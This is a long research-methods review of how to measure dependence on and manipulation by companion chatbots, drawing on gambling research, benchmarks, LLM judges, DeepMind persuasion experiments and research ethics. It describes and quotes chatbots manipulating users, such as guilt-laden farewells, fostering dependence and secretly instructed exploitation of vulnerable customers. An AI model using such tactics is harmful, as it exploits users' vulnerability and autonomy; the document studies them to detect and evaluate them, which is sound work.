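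In *Smartphones are more reinforcing than food for students*, O'Donnell and Epstein compared how hard 76 college students would work for food and for phone time. The students had gone at least three hours without food and two hours without a phone, according to Gardiner (2018), in *Choices for Students*. They worked harder for phone time, and they also offered more hypothetical money for it, at prices that ran up to $1,120 a minute, according to Vice. The result shows that the task can measure how much people want time with a device. It doesn't show that phones are addictive, because three hours is a short time to go without food and a phone gives access to friends, news and games all at once.

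### An example with a chatbot

Suppose a participant called Maya has used a warm companion chatbot for a week. In the laboratory, she can press a button to earn two-minute portions of conversation. The first portion takes 20 presses, and each further portion takes twice as many as the last. She earns three portions with 20 + 40 + 80 = 140 presses and gives up on the fourth, so her breakpoint is 80, the number of presses for the last portion she earned.

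Three weeks later she earns five portions for 620 presses, and her breakpoint is 320. At four presses a second, the fifth portion takes her 80 seconds. The sixth would take 160 seconds, longer than the conversation it would earn her. She now works four times as hard to keep chatting, although her rating of how much she enjoyed the chat has fallen from 75 to 68.

Maya may simply have become better at pressing buttons, or more eager to please the researchers. So she should also be able to earn two-minute portions of her favourite music with the same numbers of presses. If she works harder for both, the change has little to do with the chatbot. A second group should use a neutral version of the chatbot, as in these invented averages.

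| | Warm, week 1 | Warm, week 4 | Neutral, week 1 | Neutral, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the chat | 74 | 68 | 65 | 66 |
| Portions of chat earned | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Portions of music earned | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Chat portions rose by 1.1 with the warm version and by 0.2 with the neutral one, a difference of 0.9. Because the price doubles with each portion, the warm version raised the price people would pay by a factor of about 1.9 (2^0.9) relative to the neutral one. Enjoyment fell by 6 points with the warm version and rose by 1 with the neutral one. Wanting therefore rose while liking fell with the warm version, and the music results suggest that this change is specific to the chatbot.

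Each portion of conversation should cover a complete topic, because people may press the button just to hear the rest of an unfinished story. Everyone should go without the chatbot for the same length of time beforehand, since a person who chatted an hour ago may have had enough for the day. The topics should have no practical use, because someone who presses the button 640 times for help with a tax return is doing it to finish the return.

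The same task could extend the test of reward schedules. Robinson and Berridge report that rats are more attracted to a signal that predicts food half the time than to one that always predicts it. Researchers could check whether people work harder for a chatbot that was warm at random times than for one that was always warm, even if they don't enjoy it more.

### The price of going without

Researchers can measure wanting over longer periods by asking people to put a price on access to the chatbot. In their calibration study, Kirk and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for a month's access, from £0 to £30, but nobody had to pay. Asking how much people would need to be paid to give up the chatbot for a week is closer to measuring dependence, and researchers can act on the answers by making real payments.

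Suppose Maya says $12 is the least she would accept to give up the chatbot for a week. A computer then draws a random offer between $0 and $40. If the offer is $18, she receives $18 and loses access for the week. If it is $7, she receives nothing and keeps the chatbot. She has no reason to exaggerate, because if she had said $25, she would have missed an $18 offer that she preferred to the chatbot.

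A high price is not necessarily a bad sign, since most people would want a lot of money to stop talking to a close friend. Researchers learn more by asking again after the week ends. If Maya asked for $12 beforehand but would repeat the week for $4, she missed the chatbot less than she expected. Her first price may have reflected an urge more than the value of the conversations. People with low incomes may accept less money for the same sacrifice, so changes in one person's price are more informative than differences between people. Researchers also need to know whether participants switched to another chatbot during the week.

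The simplest behavioural measure is how often people return unprompted. After the paid part of a study ends, participants keep free access for another month, with no reminders, notifications or payment, and software records which days they start a conversation. Attendance in the two four-week trials could not measure this, because participants had to come back to be paid. Researchers could also send half the users a notification that shows only the companion's face. If this brings back people who then rate the conversation as poor, the cue has triggered wanting without much liking.

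### What about friendship?

One objection to treating the gap between wanting and liking as a warning sign is that the excitement of a new friendship also fades while attachment grows, and people don't usually call this dependence. Kirk and colleagues accept this about human relationships, but argue that a healthy attachment deepens as the relationship brings benefits. In their trial, people felt less understood as the weeks passed, and their health did not improve.

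This reply is only partly convincing. The feeling of being understood fell by just 1.7 points a week, and on average it stayed higher with the warm versions. Also, five to ten minutes a day with a new human friend might not improve anyone's depression score within a month. Without a human comparison, the trial cannot show that attachment to a chatbot develops differently from attachment to a person.

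However, friends and chatbots differ in availability, which weakens the objection. People usually miss a friend because they value the friend's company, but friends have needs of their own that limit how often they are available. A companion chatbot is available all night, so attachment to it could more easily displace sleep or other relationships, even if the feeling is the same.

Researchers could test the comparison by randomly assigning people to exchange messages with a warm chatbot, a neutral chatbot or a human pen pal for three months. Participants would rate their enjoyment, do the effort task and say how much money they would want for going a week without contact. If wanting rises and enjoyment fades by the same amount in the pen pal and warm chatbot groups, the gap between wanting and liking is not, by itself, evidence of dependence. The warm chatbot would look worse if its users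 worked harder for each conversation while seeing their friends less, or if they kept returning after telling the researchers that they wanted to stop.

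## What these tests add to questionnaires and transcript scoring

The experiments described so far need hundreds of participants, and some take weeks. Researchers can more cheaply ask users about their experiences or score what chatbots write. The experiments are worth the extra expense only if they reveal something these methods miss.

### Scales for chatbot addiction

Several research groups have published questionnaires that measure dependence on chatbots. But *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have not agreed on a definition of chatbot addiction. Most definitions involve excessive dependence with negative consequences. The paper uses six components of behavioural addiction proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths: the activity dominates the person's thoughts (salience), changes their mood,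 takes more and more time to have the same effect (tolerance), causes distress when it stops (withdrawal), conflicts with the rest of their life, and starts again after they try to quit (relapse).

Conflict and relapse are much better evidence of harm than salience and mood change. Someone who often thinks about a companion and chats to cheer up after work shows salience and mood change, but so does a keen football fan. Because a total score adds all six components together, an enthusiast can get the same score as someone about to lose their job over their chatbot use. Critics cited by Shen and colleagues doubt that chatbot addiction is a valid category, because they see too little evidence that it impairs people's lives.

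### What Reddit posts can support

Shen and colleagues responded to this criticism by analysing 334 Reddit entries from 14 forums in which users described addictive chatbot use. They found three types of addiction, in which people become absorbed in role-played stories, a relationship with a companion, or an endless series of questions. These types call for different tests. A farewell test suits addiction to a companion, but someone absorbed in asking questions may never say goodbye, so a test involving an errand they might forget would reveal more.

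The researchers found these entries by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked". The entries show that some people experience their chatbot use as an addiction, but they don't show how many people do or whether a particular design feature causes it.

Such accounts can also suggest features to test. Shen and colleagues quote a message that Character.AI showed to people deleting their accounts, which warned that they would lose "the love that we shared". An experimenter could randomly show people either this message or a plain confirmation, and compare how many in each group delete their accounts.

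In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 interactions with AI companions. They sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian, and inferred signs of addiction from the text. AI romantic partners were often linked to changes in mood (38%), while coaches (25%) and guardians (19%) were more often linked to disruption of daily life.

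It would be surprising if a coach disrupted people's lives more than a romantic partner did. People whose lives are already in disorder may be more likely to look for a coach, and we can't tell from the posts whether the coach caused the disruption. The sample is also uneven, with about 62% of the posts coming from the Replika forum. Agarwal and colleagues included Character.AI forum posts only if they were above a popularity threshold, which favours stories that other users liked. An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to a coach or a romantic partner built on the same model.

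### Reported and recorded gambling

Gambling companies record every bet, so researchers can check what gamblers say against what they did. Heirene, Wang and Gainsbury (2021), in *Accuracy of Self-Reported Gambling Frequency and Outcomes*, asked customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost in the past 30 days, and gave worked examples of how to calculate it. Only 4% came within 10% of the true figure, and 65% underestimated their losses. Only 7% came within 10% of their true number of bets, although the researchers had expected people to remember this better because it requires no calculation.

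Santos, Heirene and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Gaming Machine Consumers’ Understanding of Past & Future Spending*, repeated the exercise with slot machine customers at a Sydney club. Nine of the 154 people (5.8%) estimated their net result to within 10%. Six were exactly right, but three of those had not played at all. The sample is small compared with the 4,301 customers the club invited.

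Even fewer of the Sydney customers (2.6%) accurately reported their spending, but that figure is probably misleading. The survey's examples described spending as the cash a person loads into a machine, whereas the club's records counted total stakes, including winnings that the player bet again. Many customers who appeared to underestimate their spending may have been honestly reporting the cash they loaded.

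The definition of accuracy matters just as much. In *Self-Reported Losses Versus Actual Losses in Online Gambling*, Auer and Griffiths (2016) surveyed 1,335 Norwegian online gamblers and, according to Heirene and colleagues, classed 74% as accurate about the past month. Gamblers counted as accurate if the loss they reported was within one average bet of their actual loss. By this rule, a man whose average bet is $20 is accurate if he lost $30 and reports losing $15, half the true amount. An earlier study applied the same rule over longer periods and, according to *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits*, classed 13% as accurate over three months and 7% over twelve.

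*How accurate are self-reports?* (2026) compares a Finnish population survey with the records of the gambling operator Veikkaus. Few individuals answered accurately, but their errors averaged out enough that the average answers matched the records well. A questionnaire may therefore be good enough to compare two large groups, provided both groups make similar errors.

A manipulative chatbot could make people underestimate their use more than a neutral one does, which would distort a comparison based on questionnaires. Suppose people use a neutral chatbot for 20 minutes and report 19, while people with a more absorbing version use it for 30 minutes and report 21 because they lost track of time. The questionnaire would show a difference of two minutes instead of the actual ten. With both logs and answers, researchers can measure the extra use and show that people were unaware of it. They still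 need to ask about loneliness and regret, which logs don't record.

### Warning signs in account data

According to *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* (Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka), many gambling regulators require operators to identify customers with gambling problems, and online operators often use algorithms to do this. The algorithms look for behavioural markers, which *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (2025) compares to biomarkers, the measurable signs of disease.

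*Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* used data from several countries to predict which customers would later ban themselves from a site. Customers were more likely to do so if they deposited money repeatedly within a session, used several payment methods, played many types of game, or often used tools such as spending limits. The last result is partly circular, because worried gamblers tend both to set limits and to ban themselves.

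Self-exclusion is also an imperfect proxy for harm, since many people harmed by gambling never exclude themselves. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a systematic review, notes that studies of this kind check their predictions against such proxies rather than clinical diagnoses. Relatively few compare account data with players' own reports. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* cites four earlier studies that used AI methods to predict self-exclusion, but only two that predicted self-reported problems.

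Possible markers of harm in companion app users include deleting and reinstalling the app, returning minutes after saying goodbye, and repeatedly raising a time limit they had set. Researchers would need to check whether people with these markers report more harm. Even good markers would only identify users at risk, not show which feature of the app put them at risk. Outsiders would also need the company's cooperation to see the data.

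### Benchmarks and simulated users

Scoring transcripts requires no human users. A benchmark gives many chatbots the same prompts and scores their replies. Akbulut and colleagues describe DarkBench, one of the best known, as a test of single replies for manipulative patterns such as sycophancy and attempts to retain the user. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) provides 401 examples in seven categories of harm, with paired safe and unsafe replies annotated by experts.

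A single reply shows little about how a relationship develops, so newer benchmarks, such as *CogManip* (2026), score longer conversations. Many use a simulated user, which is a second language model playing a person. AnthroBench looks for humanlike behaviour over five exchanges, and for most behaviours, at least half of the instances first appeared after the first exchange. AnthroBench also checked its measurements in a study with 1,101 people, a step that would strengthen any benchmark.

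*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for attachment to chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4 played four characters, including a recently widowed retiree who starts with small talk. In some conversations, the character increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. In the control conversations, the character did none of these. Eight models took part in 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges. Two other language model instances then scored every reply on seven signals, from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment). The reply "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7" scored 3 for encouraging dependence.

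The simulated user had instructions to keep escalating even if the chatbot resisted, so the scores measure how a chatbot responds to someone determined to become attached. They provide little evidence about whether it would start such a relationship with a user who wanted help with homework.

Benchmarks are particularly useful when a company hides its instructions to the model. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) considers chatbots whose owners have secretly told them to exploit vulnerable customers. An auditor who sees only the replies has to work out which chatbots have such instructions. The paper provides a controlled data set from 15 models, which lets researchers study this problem without exploiting any customers.

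### When two model judges disagree

Singh and colleagues used two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, which often disagreed about the effect of pressure. In 10 of 24 planned comparisons between pressured and control conversations, only one judge's scores showed a significant effect. In seven comparisons, the effects pointed in opposite directions. These disagreements occurred even though the judges' scores across all 800 conversations had a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 means that both put the conversations in the same order.

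The judges used the scale differently. Claude gave a score of 0 to 52.4% of replies, while GPT-5.2 gave it to only 8.9% and usually chose 1. Suppose a chatbot firmly keeps its distance in the control conversations but gives neutral replies under pressure. Claude might score these 0 and 1, while GPT-5.2 might score both 1, so only Claude's scores would show an increase. Both judges would still rank this chatbot below one that declares its love for the user, so the overall correlation stays high. The correlation averaged only 0.47 within a single chatbot's conversations, where the researchers looked for effects.

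The judges agreed on how to rank the eight chatbots (a correlation of 0.98) but not on how far apart the scores were. With Claude as the judge, the highest average score was 7.1 times the lowest. With GPT-5.2, it was 2.4 times the lowest. Singh and colleagues therefore trust the ranking but not the size of the differences.

The two Claude models in the test had the lowest scores, and a Claude model was both the simulated user and the main judge. Bias toward Claude models in the judging is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-5.2, as a second judge, produced nearly the same ranking. But the simulated user could still have affected the scores, because both judges scored the same conversations.

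### Google DeepMind's studies

Akbulut and colleagues measured both what Gemini 3 Pro wrote and how it affected the people who read it. Their nine experiments had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investment and health supplements.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them read information cards, while the rest chatted for at least five exchanges with a model that had a covert goal. For half of those who chatted, the system prompt also included instructions to use manipulative cues. Everyone then gave their view again and made two decisions. The first was whether to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see a financial adviser. The second involved their bonus payment, which they could donate to a campaign, invest, or exchange for a trial of a supplement.

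People who initially disagreed with the model counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint, even if they only moved from 49 to 51. People who were neutral or already agreed counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Outcome | Told to use cues | Covert goal only | Cards |
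|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: sought advice | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
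| Health: strengthened view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: sought advice | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The chatbots changed views about investments much more than the cards did. On health, the chatbot that wasn't asked to use cues strengthened people's views less often than the cards did. The two topics are hard to compare, however, because the health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive. Results from India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

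Asking the model for manipulative cues made a significant difference in only three of the 12 rows: the strengthening of views about finance and both measures of belief about health. It made no significant difference to any of the decisions.

### Why the text cannot stand for the effect

The researchers also had a language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and the maligning of other groups. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot prompted to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the chatbot that was not. Even so, the two chatbots did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

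The two chatbots may still have differed in how persuasive they were. Based on the paper's counts, the share of people who changed their minds could plausibly have been anywhere from 3 percentage points lower to 10 points higher with the chatbot told to use cues than with the other. But someone who had seen only the transcripts would probably have expected a much larger gap. The cue rates also apply only to policy, because the researchers had validated their judge only on that subject. In health, where the request for cues did change beliefs, nobody knows how many cues people saw.

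People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while people whose chatbot maligned other groups or cast doubt on their sources of information were more likely to. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests. The direction of cause is also unclear. A model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

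A high score for cues therefore doesn't show that a chatbot changes what people do, nor does a large effect show that it manipulated anyone. The chatbot that wasn't asked to use cues may have convinced people with good arguments while the other relied partly on pressure, even though their results were similar. This is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy.

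A judge also finds only what its instructions describe. The eight cues would probably cover a companion's appeal to guilt, such as "Please don't leave, I need you!", but might not cover "I want to say one more thing", the reply that kept people longest in the farewell experiment.

Even for the listed cues, the judge was reliable only on clear examples. It labeled 94.8% of those correctly, but agreed with human raters on only 57.3% of a set of difficult ones. People also disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the model and −0.05 with ordinary raters. Borderline manipulation may have no settled definition for a judge to learn.

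With simulated users, 64.5% of replies contained cues when the prompt asked for them and 22.3% did when it did not, more than double the rates with real people. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. A benchmark that relies on simulated users could therefore exaggerate how often real users encounter manipulation.

The experiments also have limits as evidence about companion chatbots. They involved a short, low-stakes text conversation about a decision. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings they did not test. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year may respond to appeals to guilt very differently from a stranger discussing high-speed rail.

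### Incremental validity

Incremental validity is how much a new measure improves prediction beyond the measures already in use. A chatbot test that predicts which users come to harm would still be a waste of money if a two-minute questionnaire predicted this equally well.

Researchers usually assess it with regression, which predicts one quantity from several others. The statistic *R*² is the share of the variation between people that the prediction accounts for, from 0% to 100%. They calculate it with and without the new measure:

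Δ*R*² = *R*²(with the new measure) − *R*²(without it)

In the dark flow experiment, for example, researchers tested 110 gamblers in a casino lobby. They predicted the gamblers' scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), adding one questionnaire at a time.

| Questionnaire added | Increase in *R*² | Total *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 16.5 points | 16.5% |
| Mindfulness in everyday life | 8.6 points | 25.1% |
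| Proneness to boredom | 0.0 points | 25.1% |
| Dark flow | 3.2 points | 28.3% |

Dark flow therefore added 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. To test whether this could be chance, researchers compare the gain with the variation that remains unexplained. With *n* people and *k* predictors, the test statistic for one added measure is

*F* = Δ*R*² ÷ [(1 − *R*²) ÷ (*n* − *k* − 1)].

Here, *n* is 109 because one person did not complete the depression questions, and *k* is 4. This gives 0.032 ÷ (0.717 ÷ 104) ≈ 4.6, close to the published value of 4.69 (*p* = .033). A gain this large would be fairly unlikely if dark flow added nothing.

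The result is still modest because the PGSI covers the past year, so the regression did not predict future harm. Every measure was also a questionnaire that the same people answered on the same day. If the depression scale misses some of a person's depression, and depressed people become more absorbed, dark flow scores can appear to add information when they only reflect what the scale missed.

### An incremental validity test for chatbots

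A chatbot study should predict a later outcome that researchers can record. For example, 600 regular users of a companion app could each choose a bedtime, and the app would log how many nights they chat past it over the next three months. At the start, the researchers would measure the users' loneliness, depression and daily use, give them an addiction scale, and score their recent transcripts for pressure from the chatbot. Each person would also take an extinction test, which counts the messages they send after the warm replies stop. The results below are invented.

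| Measures in the prediction | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Loneliness, depression and logged minutes of use | 18% |
| The above and the addiction scale | 24% |
| The above and the transcript score | 25% |
| The above and the extinction test | 28% |

In this example, the extinction test adds three points beyond what all the other measures contribute. A sample of 600 users gives about an 80% chance of detecting even a one-point gain. The researchers should fit the regression on 400 of the users and check its predictions on the other 200, because adding almost any measure improves the fit to the users the regression was fitted on.

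The order of the rows matters too. If people who score high on the addiction scale also persist longer, the two measures overlap, and whichever is entered first gets credit for the overlap. Putting the persistence test last is right here, because the question is whether it adds anything to the measures that are easier to collect.

A test also has to give similar results when the same person takes it twice. Someone may send 30 messages after the rewards stop on Monday but only three on Thursday because they are tired. A measure that varies this much can still compare large groups, since the variation averages out, but it will predict little about individuals. The extinction test is hard to repeat because people learn that the warmth may stop. The effort task, in which people press a button to earn portions of conversation, is easier to repeat.

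A test can fail this assessment and still be worth running. Incremental validity measures how well a test distinguishes between people, so it can miss the effect of a design feature that influences everyone equally. If a pleading farewell keeps every user for exactly one extra minute, their responses don't differ, so they can't improve predictions and the gain in *R*² is zero. The randomized experiment would still show that the farewell caused the delay.

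Researchers can also test whether chatbots' transcript scores predict their experimental results. Each chatbot is then one data point, so a benchmark with eight models, like *CoMPASS*, provides only eight. A company could get more data points by building 30 or 40 versions of one chatbot and randomly assigning users among them.

### What human experiments cost

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gives an idea of the expense. If all of the roughly 2,000 participants had attended all 20 sessions of five to ten minutes, paying them £12 an hour for the chats alone would have cost between £40,000 and £80,000, before questionnaires and staff.

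The experiments also take time. Google published some of the DeepMind results with Gemini 3 Pro's model card in 2025, but the full study appeared only in March 2026. Most outside researchers have to wait until a model is released, so their results may concern a product that the company has already replaced. Benchmark results can also be late, as when Singh and colleagues chose models available in April 2026 and published in November. But their code is public, and anyone can run it on a new model without recruiting participants.

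No research group could run month-long trials of every release, so it makes more sense to test features that many products share. A finding that people stay when a chatbot withholds "one more thing" may be more likely to apply to next year's models than a finding about one model's overall warmth.

### Choosing a method

| Question | Most suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What kinds of problems do users describe? | Interviews and forum posts | Cannot show how common the problems are |
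| How many users are distressed or want to cut down? | Questionnaire for a random sample of users | Depends on memory and on who answers |
| When and how long do people use the app? | Account records | Do not show why, and the company controls them |
| How often does the chatbot write manipulative text? | Transcript scoring with several judges | Does not show the effect on readers |
| Does a feature change what people do, and why? | Randomized experiment | Slow, expensive and limited to a few features |

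Transcript scoring can also help decide which chatbots deserve an experiment. A regulator that can afford experiments on only 12 of 40 companion apps could first run a benchmark on all 40, using judges from at least two companies, and select the eight apps with the highest scores. Ranking the apps is more useful than setting a fixed cut-off, since judges tend to agree on the order of chatbots even when they disagree on the scores.

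The regulator should choose the other four apps at random from the remaining 32. If it tested only high-scoring apps, it would never find out what the benchmark misses. If one of the four keeps people using it against their wishes, the best estimate would be that about eight of the 32 do. Four apps are too few for a precise estimate, but even one such case would be a reason to improve the screen.

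Scoring replies one at a time will miss some features. For example, a companion chatbot may manipulate users through the random timing of its warmth, even if no single reply is objectionable. Notifications and account deletion messages do not appear in the transcripts. User complaints and warning signs in account data should therefore also be grounds for testing an app. When an experiment finds an effective tactic that the judges missed, researchers can add it to the judges' instructions and rescore the saved transcripts from all 40 apps.

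## What ethics review allows

University researchers usually need an ethics board's approval before running experiments like these. Gambling researchers have worked under this rule for decades. They protect participants well, but partly by making laboratory play less like real gambling and by excluding some of the people the research is meant to help.

### Playing with the laboratory's money

Dixon and colleagues gave students $200 to play Lobstermania with. They paid each student $10 for taking part and up to $20 more for doing well, so every player went home with at least $10. The researchers admit that this is not the same as gambling with one's own money and call it "an ethically unavoidable limitation".

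Murch and colleagues gave players $40 to gamble with and converted the remaining credit into a bonus of between $2 and $12. They wanted players to care about the result but could not promise to pay a real machine's jackpots. If the conversion was linear over the range of final balances, from $6.03 to $72.80, a dollar of credit was worth about 15 cents, so a 20-cent bet risked only 3 cents of the player's bonus.

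Chatbot researchers can only partly copy this solution, because they can give a participant $40 to lose but cannot replace a lost evening or night's sleep. They can pay people for extra minutes, as De Freitas and colleagues did, or offer a bonus that shrinks as the person keeps chatting.

Gambling researchers also protect people by excluding them. All of Dixon's students scored 0 or 1 out of 27 on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). Murch and colleagues excluded high-risk students, and any community players who had tried to cut down, including through treatment or by banning themselves from a casino. The rule for community players makes sense, because half an hour at a real machine could set back someone who is trying to quit. But it admitted people with serious problems who had never tried to stop. The people it excluded, who had tried to cut down and perhaps failed, could provide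 the best evidence on whether a machine overrides a person's intentions.

A chatbot study can include too few of the people most at risk, even if it excludes no one. Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the UK population, and 4% of participants already used AI daily for companionship or emotional support. That is about 81 people, or 16 for each of the five chatbot versions, which is too few to show how daily users respond to each one.

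### Minimal risk

American ethics boards work from the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979 and the US Department of Health and Human Services publishes in full as *Read the Belmont Report*. Its three main requirements are that people give informed consent, that the expected benefits justify the risks, and that researchers select participants fairly. According to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, an agency that waives the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, must explain how its decision is consistent with these principles.

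Ethics boards first ask whether a study poses more than minimal risk. Under the Common Rule, a risk is minimal if the harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. Under Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement, which applies to the universities where Dixon and Murch ran their studies, boards compare the risk with the risks participants face in the parts of their everyday lives that relate to the research.

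Under the Canadian wording, whether an experiment is low-risk depends partly on what the participant is used to. A chatbot that begs people to stay can be low-risk for someone whose companion app does this every night, but not for someone who has never used such an app. The danger is that if an app is already harming its users, a researcher could expose them to more of the same harm and call it ordinary.

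The National Academies' *Proposed Revisions to the Common Rule for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2014) found very little in the Common Rule or later guidance to help review boards define or assess risk.

Some studies are exempt from full review. Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* reproduces the US exemption for interventions that are brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to offend or embarrass anyone, such as playing an online game. An advisory committee applied the exemption to examples in guidance published by HHS (2017). In one example, which the committee considered exempt, students browse a social media site and then researchers time how long they persist at an unsolvable word puzzle. In another, students use a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team poses as a prospective date and rejects them. This is not exempt, because many students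 would feel ashamed or humiliated, even after learning that the rejection was staged.

The extinction test for chatbots resembles both examples. Like the puzzle, it measures how long people persist at something that no longer rewards them. But a companion chatbot that starts giving cold replies after someone has confided in it is uncomfortably similar to the dating app, so a board should review the test in full. The spreadsheet test of praise is more like the puzzle and could plausibly be exempt.

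A study that uses electrodes can't be exempt, even if they are harmless, because the committee excluded all sensors applied to the body. A study that has people chat for a month can't be exempt either, because an exempt intervention must fit into a few hours on a single day. For that reason, the committee rejected an exemption for a study that played music in nursing-home bedrooms every night for two weeks. Studies that aren't exempt can still go ahead with a board's approval, and some qualify for a faster review.

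### Consent when the purpose would spoil the test

Participants who are told that a study tests whether guilt stops them from leaving may well leave immediately to prove that it doesn't. The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold this information only if doing so is truly necessary, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief participants, or explain the study to them afterwards. Researchers must also answer direct questions truthfully and may never hide a risk to persuade people to join.

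The US exemption also requires participants to agree in advance to being misled. A consent form can meet this requirement without revealing the hypothesis: "We will not explain some features of this study until it is over." A better form would also list what the chatbot might do, such as flattering participants, disagreeing with them, becoming less friendly or urging them to keep talking. Participants would then know the worst that could happen, but not which behaviour the researchers are studying.

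Researchers can check whether the fuller form spoils the result by giving it to half the people in a pilot study and the short form to the rest. Suppose a needy farewell keeps people for 40 extra seconds after the short form and 37 after the fuller one. Secrecy is then unnecessary, so the first condition fails. If the effect instead falls to 5 seconds, the researchers have a good case for secrecy and some evidence that a warning protects people. Based on how much times varied in the farewell experiment, a pilot would need about 480 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large.

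Akbulut and colleagues withheld information from participants and also gave them false information. They told participants in their finance and health studies that they were testing a new AI platform, and said that local non-profits were partners in the policy study. The non-profits, investment funds, supplements, donations and investment returns were all invented.

Inventing the products made the studies safer, because participants couldn't later buy a supplement that didn't exist. It offered less protection in the policy study, where the chatbot argued about real political questions and people could leave with changed views. The researchers also barred participants from leaving the browser window, so that they couldn't look up the non-profits. This kept the deception intact, but it also stopped participants from checking what they were told, which is one of the main ways people defend themselves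 against manipulation outside a laboratory.

Afterwards, participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz on it. A quiz can confirm that people understood the debrief, but not that they have stopped believing what was false. In a 1975 experiment, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave students false scores for telling real suicide notes from fictitious ones. Even after the students learned that the scores were fake, those given high scores still rated their ability higher than those given low scores did. A chatbot study should therefore repeat its main question after the debrief, and again a week later.

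Farewell tests are hard to reconcile with participants' right to withdraw from research at any time, because the tests measure what happens when a chatbot urges people not to leave. De Freitas and colleagues reduced the conflict by running the test only after the required chat was over. The conflict was more direct in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where one of the weekly tests of influence was a discussion of the participant's willingness to continue with the study itself. Both kinds of study need a separate button that lets people withdraw without a reply from the chatbot and without losing money they have already earned.

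### The Reddit experiment

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments, without asking for consent, on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posed as ordinary users. One claimed to be a rape survivor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to guess the other person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their posting history.

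The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-generated comments. Its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had finished, and told the community about it in April 2025. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the committee's advice was not binding. The university later issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish its results.

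The researchers could have recruited forum users who agreed that, at some point in the next two months, an AI might reply to them under a false identity. They argued that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic, which is partly true, since people who know they are arguing with a machine may be harder to persuade. But by the sixth week, most of these volunteers would probably have stopped looking for the AI. Volunteers may also differ from other users, which would have been a real drawback. The unannounced experiment was worse, because it deceived people about a supposed survivor's trauma and produced no published findings.

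Participants in the studies by Akbulut, De Freitas and Kirk at least knew they were in a study and talking to a machine. The researchers concealed only the study's purpose or, in the DeepMind studies, its fictional setting. A companion chatbot study has little reason to conceal more, because real users of these apps know, or can easily find out, that they are talking to a machine.

### Vulnerable adults and minors

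Excluding everyone who is lonely or depressed would make a chatbot study easier to approve but much less useful. The Belmont Report does not require this. It calls for less burdened groups to take on the risks of research first, except when the research is directly related to the condition of the vulnerable group. A study of whether pleading chatbots keep lonely people from leaving fits that exception.

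Researchers could start with a single session for adults who have no current mental health problems. If few participants are distressed, researchers could then admit regular users of companion apps, followed by people who say they want to cut down, with a clinician available. People in immediate danger should receive help instead of being enrolled.

Payment also needs care because, according to the Belmont Report, an ordinary reward can become an undue influence if the person is especially vulnerable. The proposed test of how much money people would accept to give up a chatbot for a week offers up to $40. Someone who is short of money and relies on the chatbot every night might take the offer and have a miserable week. The researchers should let participants return to the chatbot early and keep the payment for the days they completed, and the day of return is also a useful measure.

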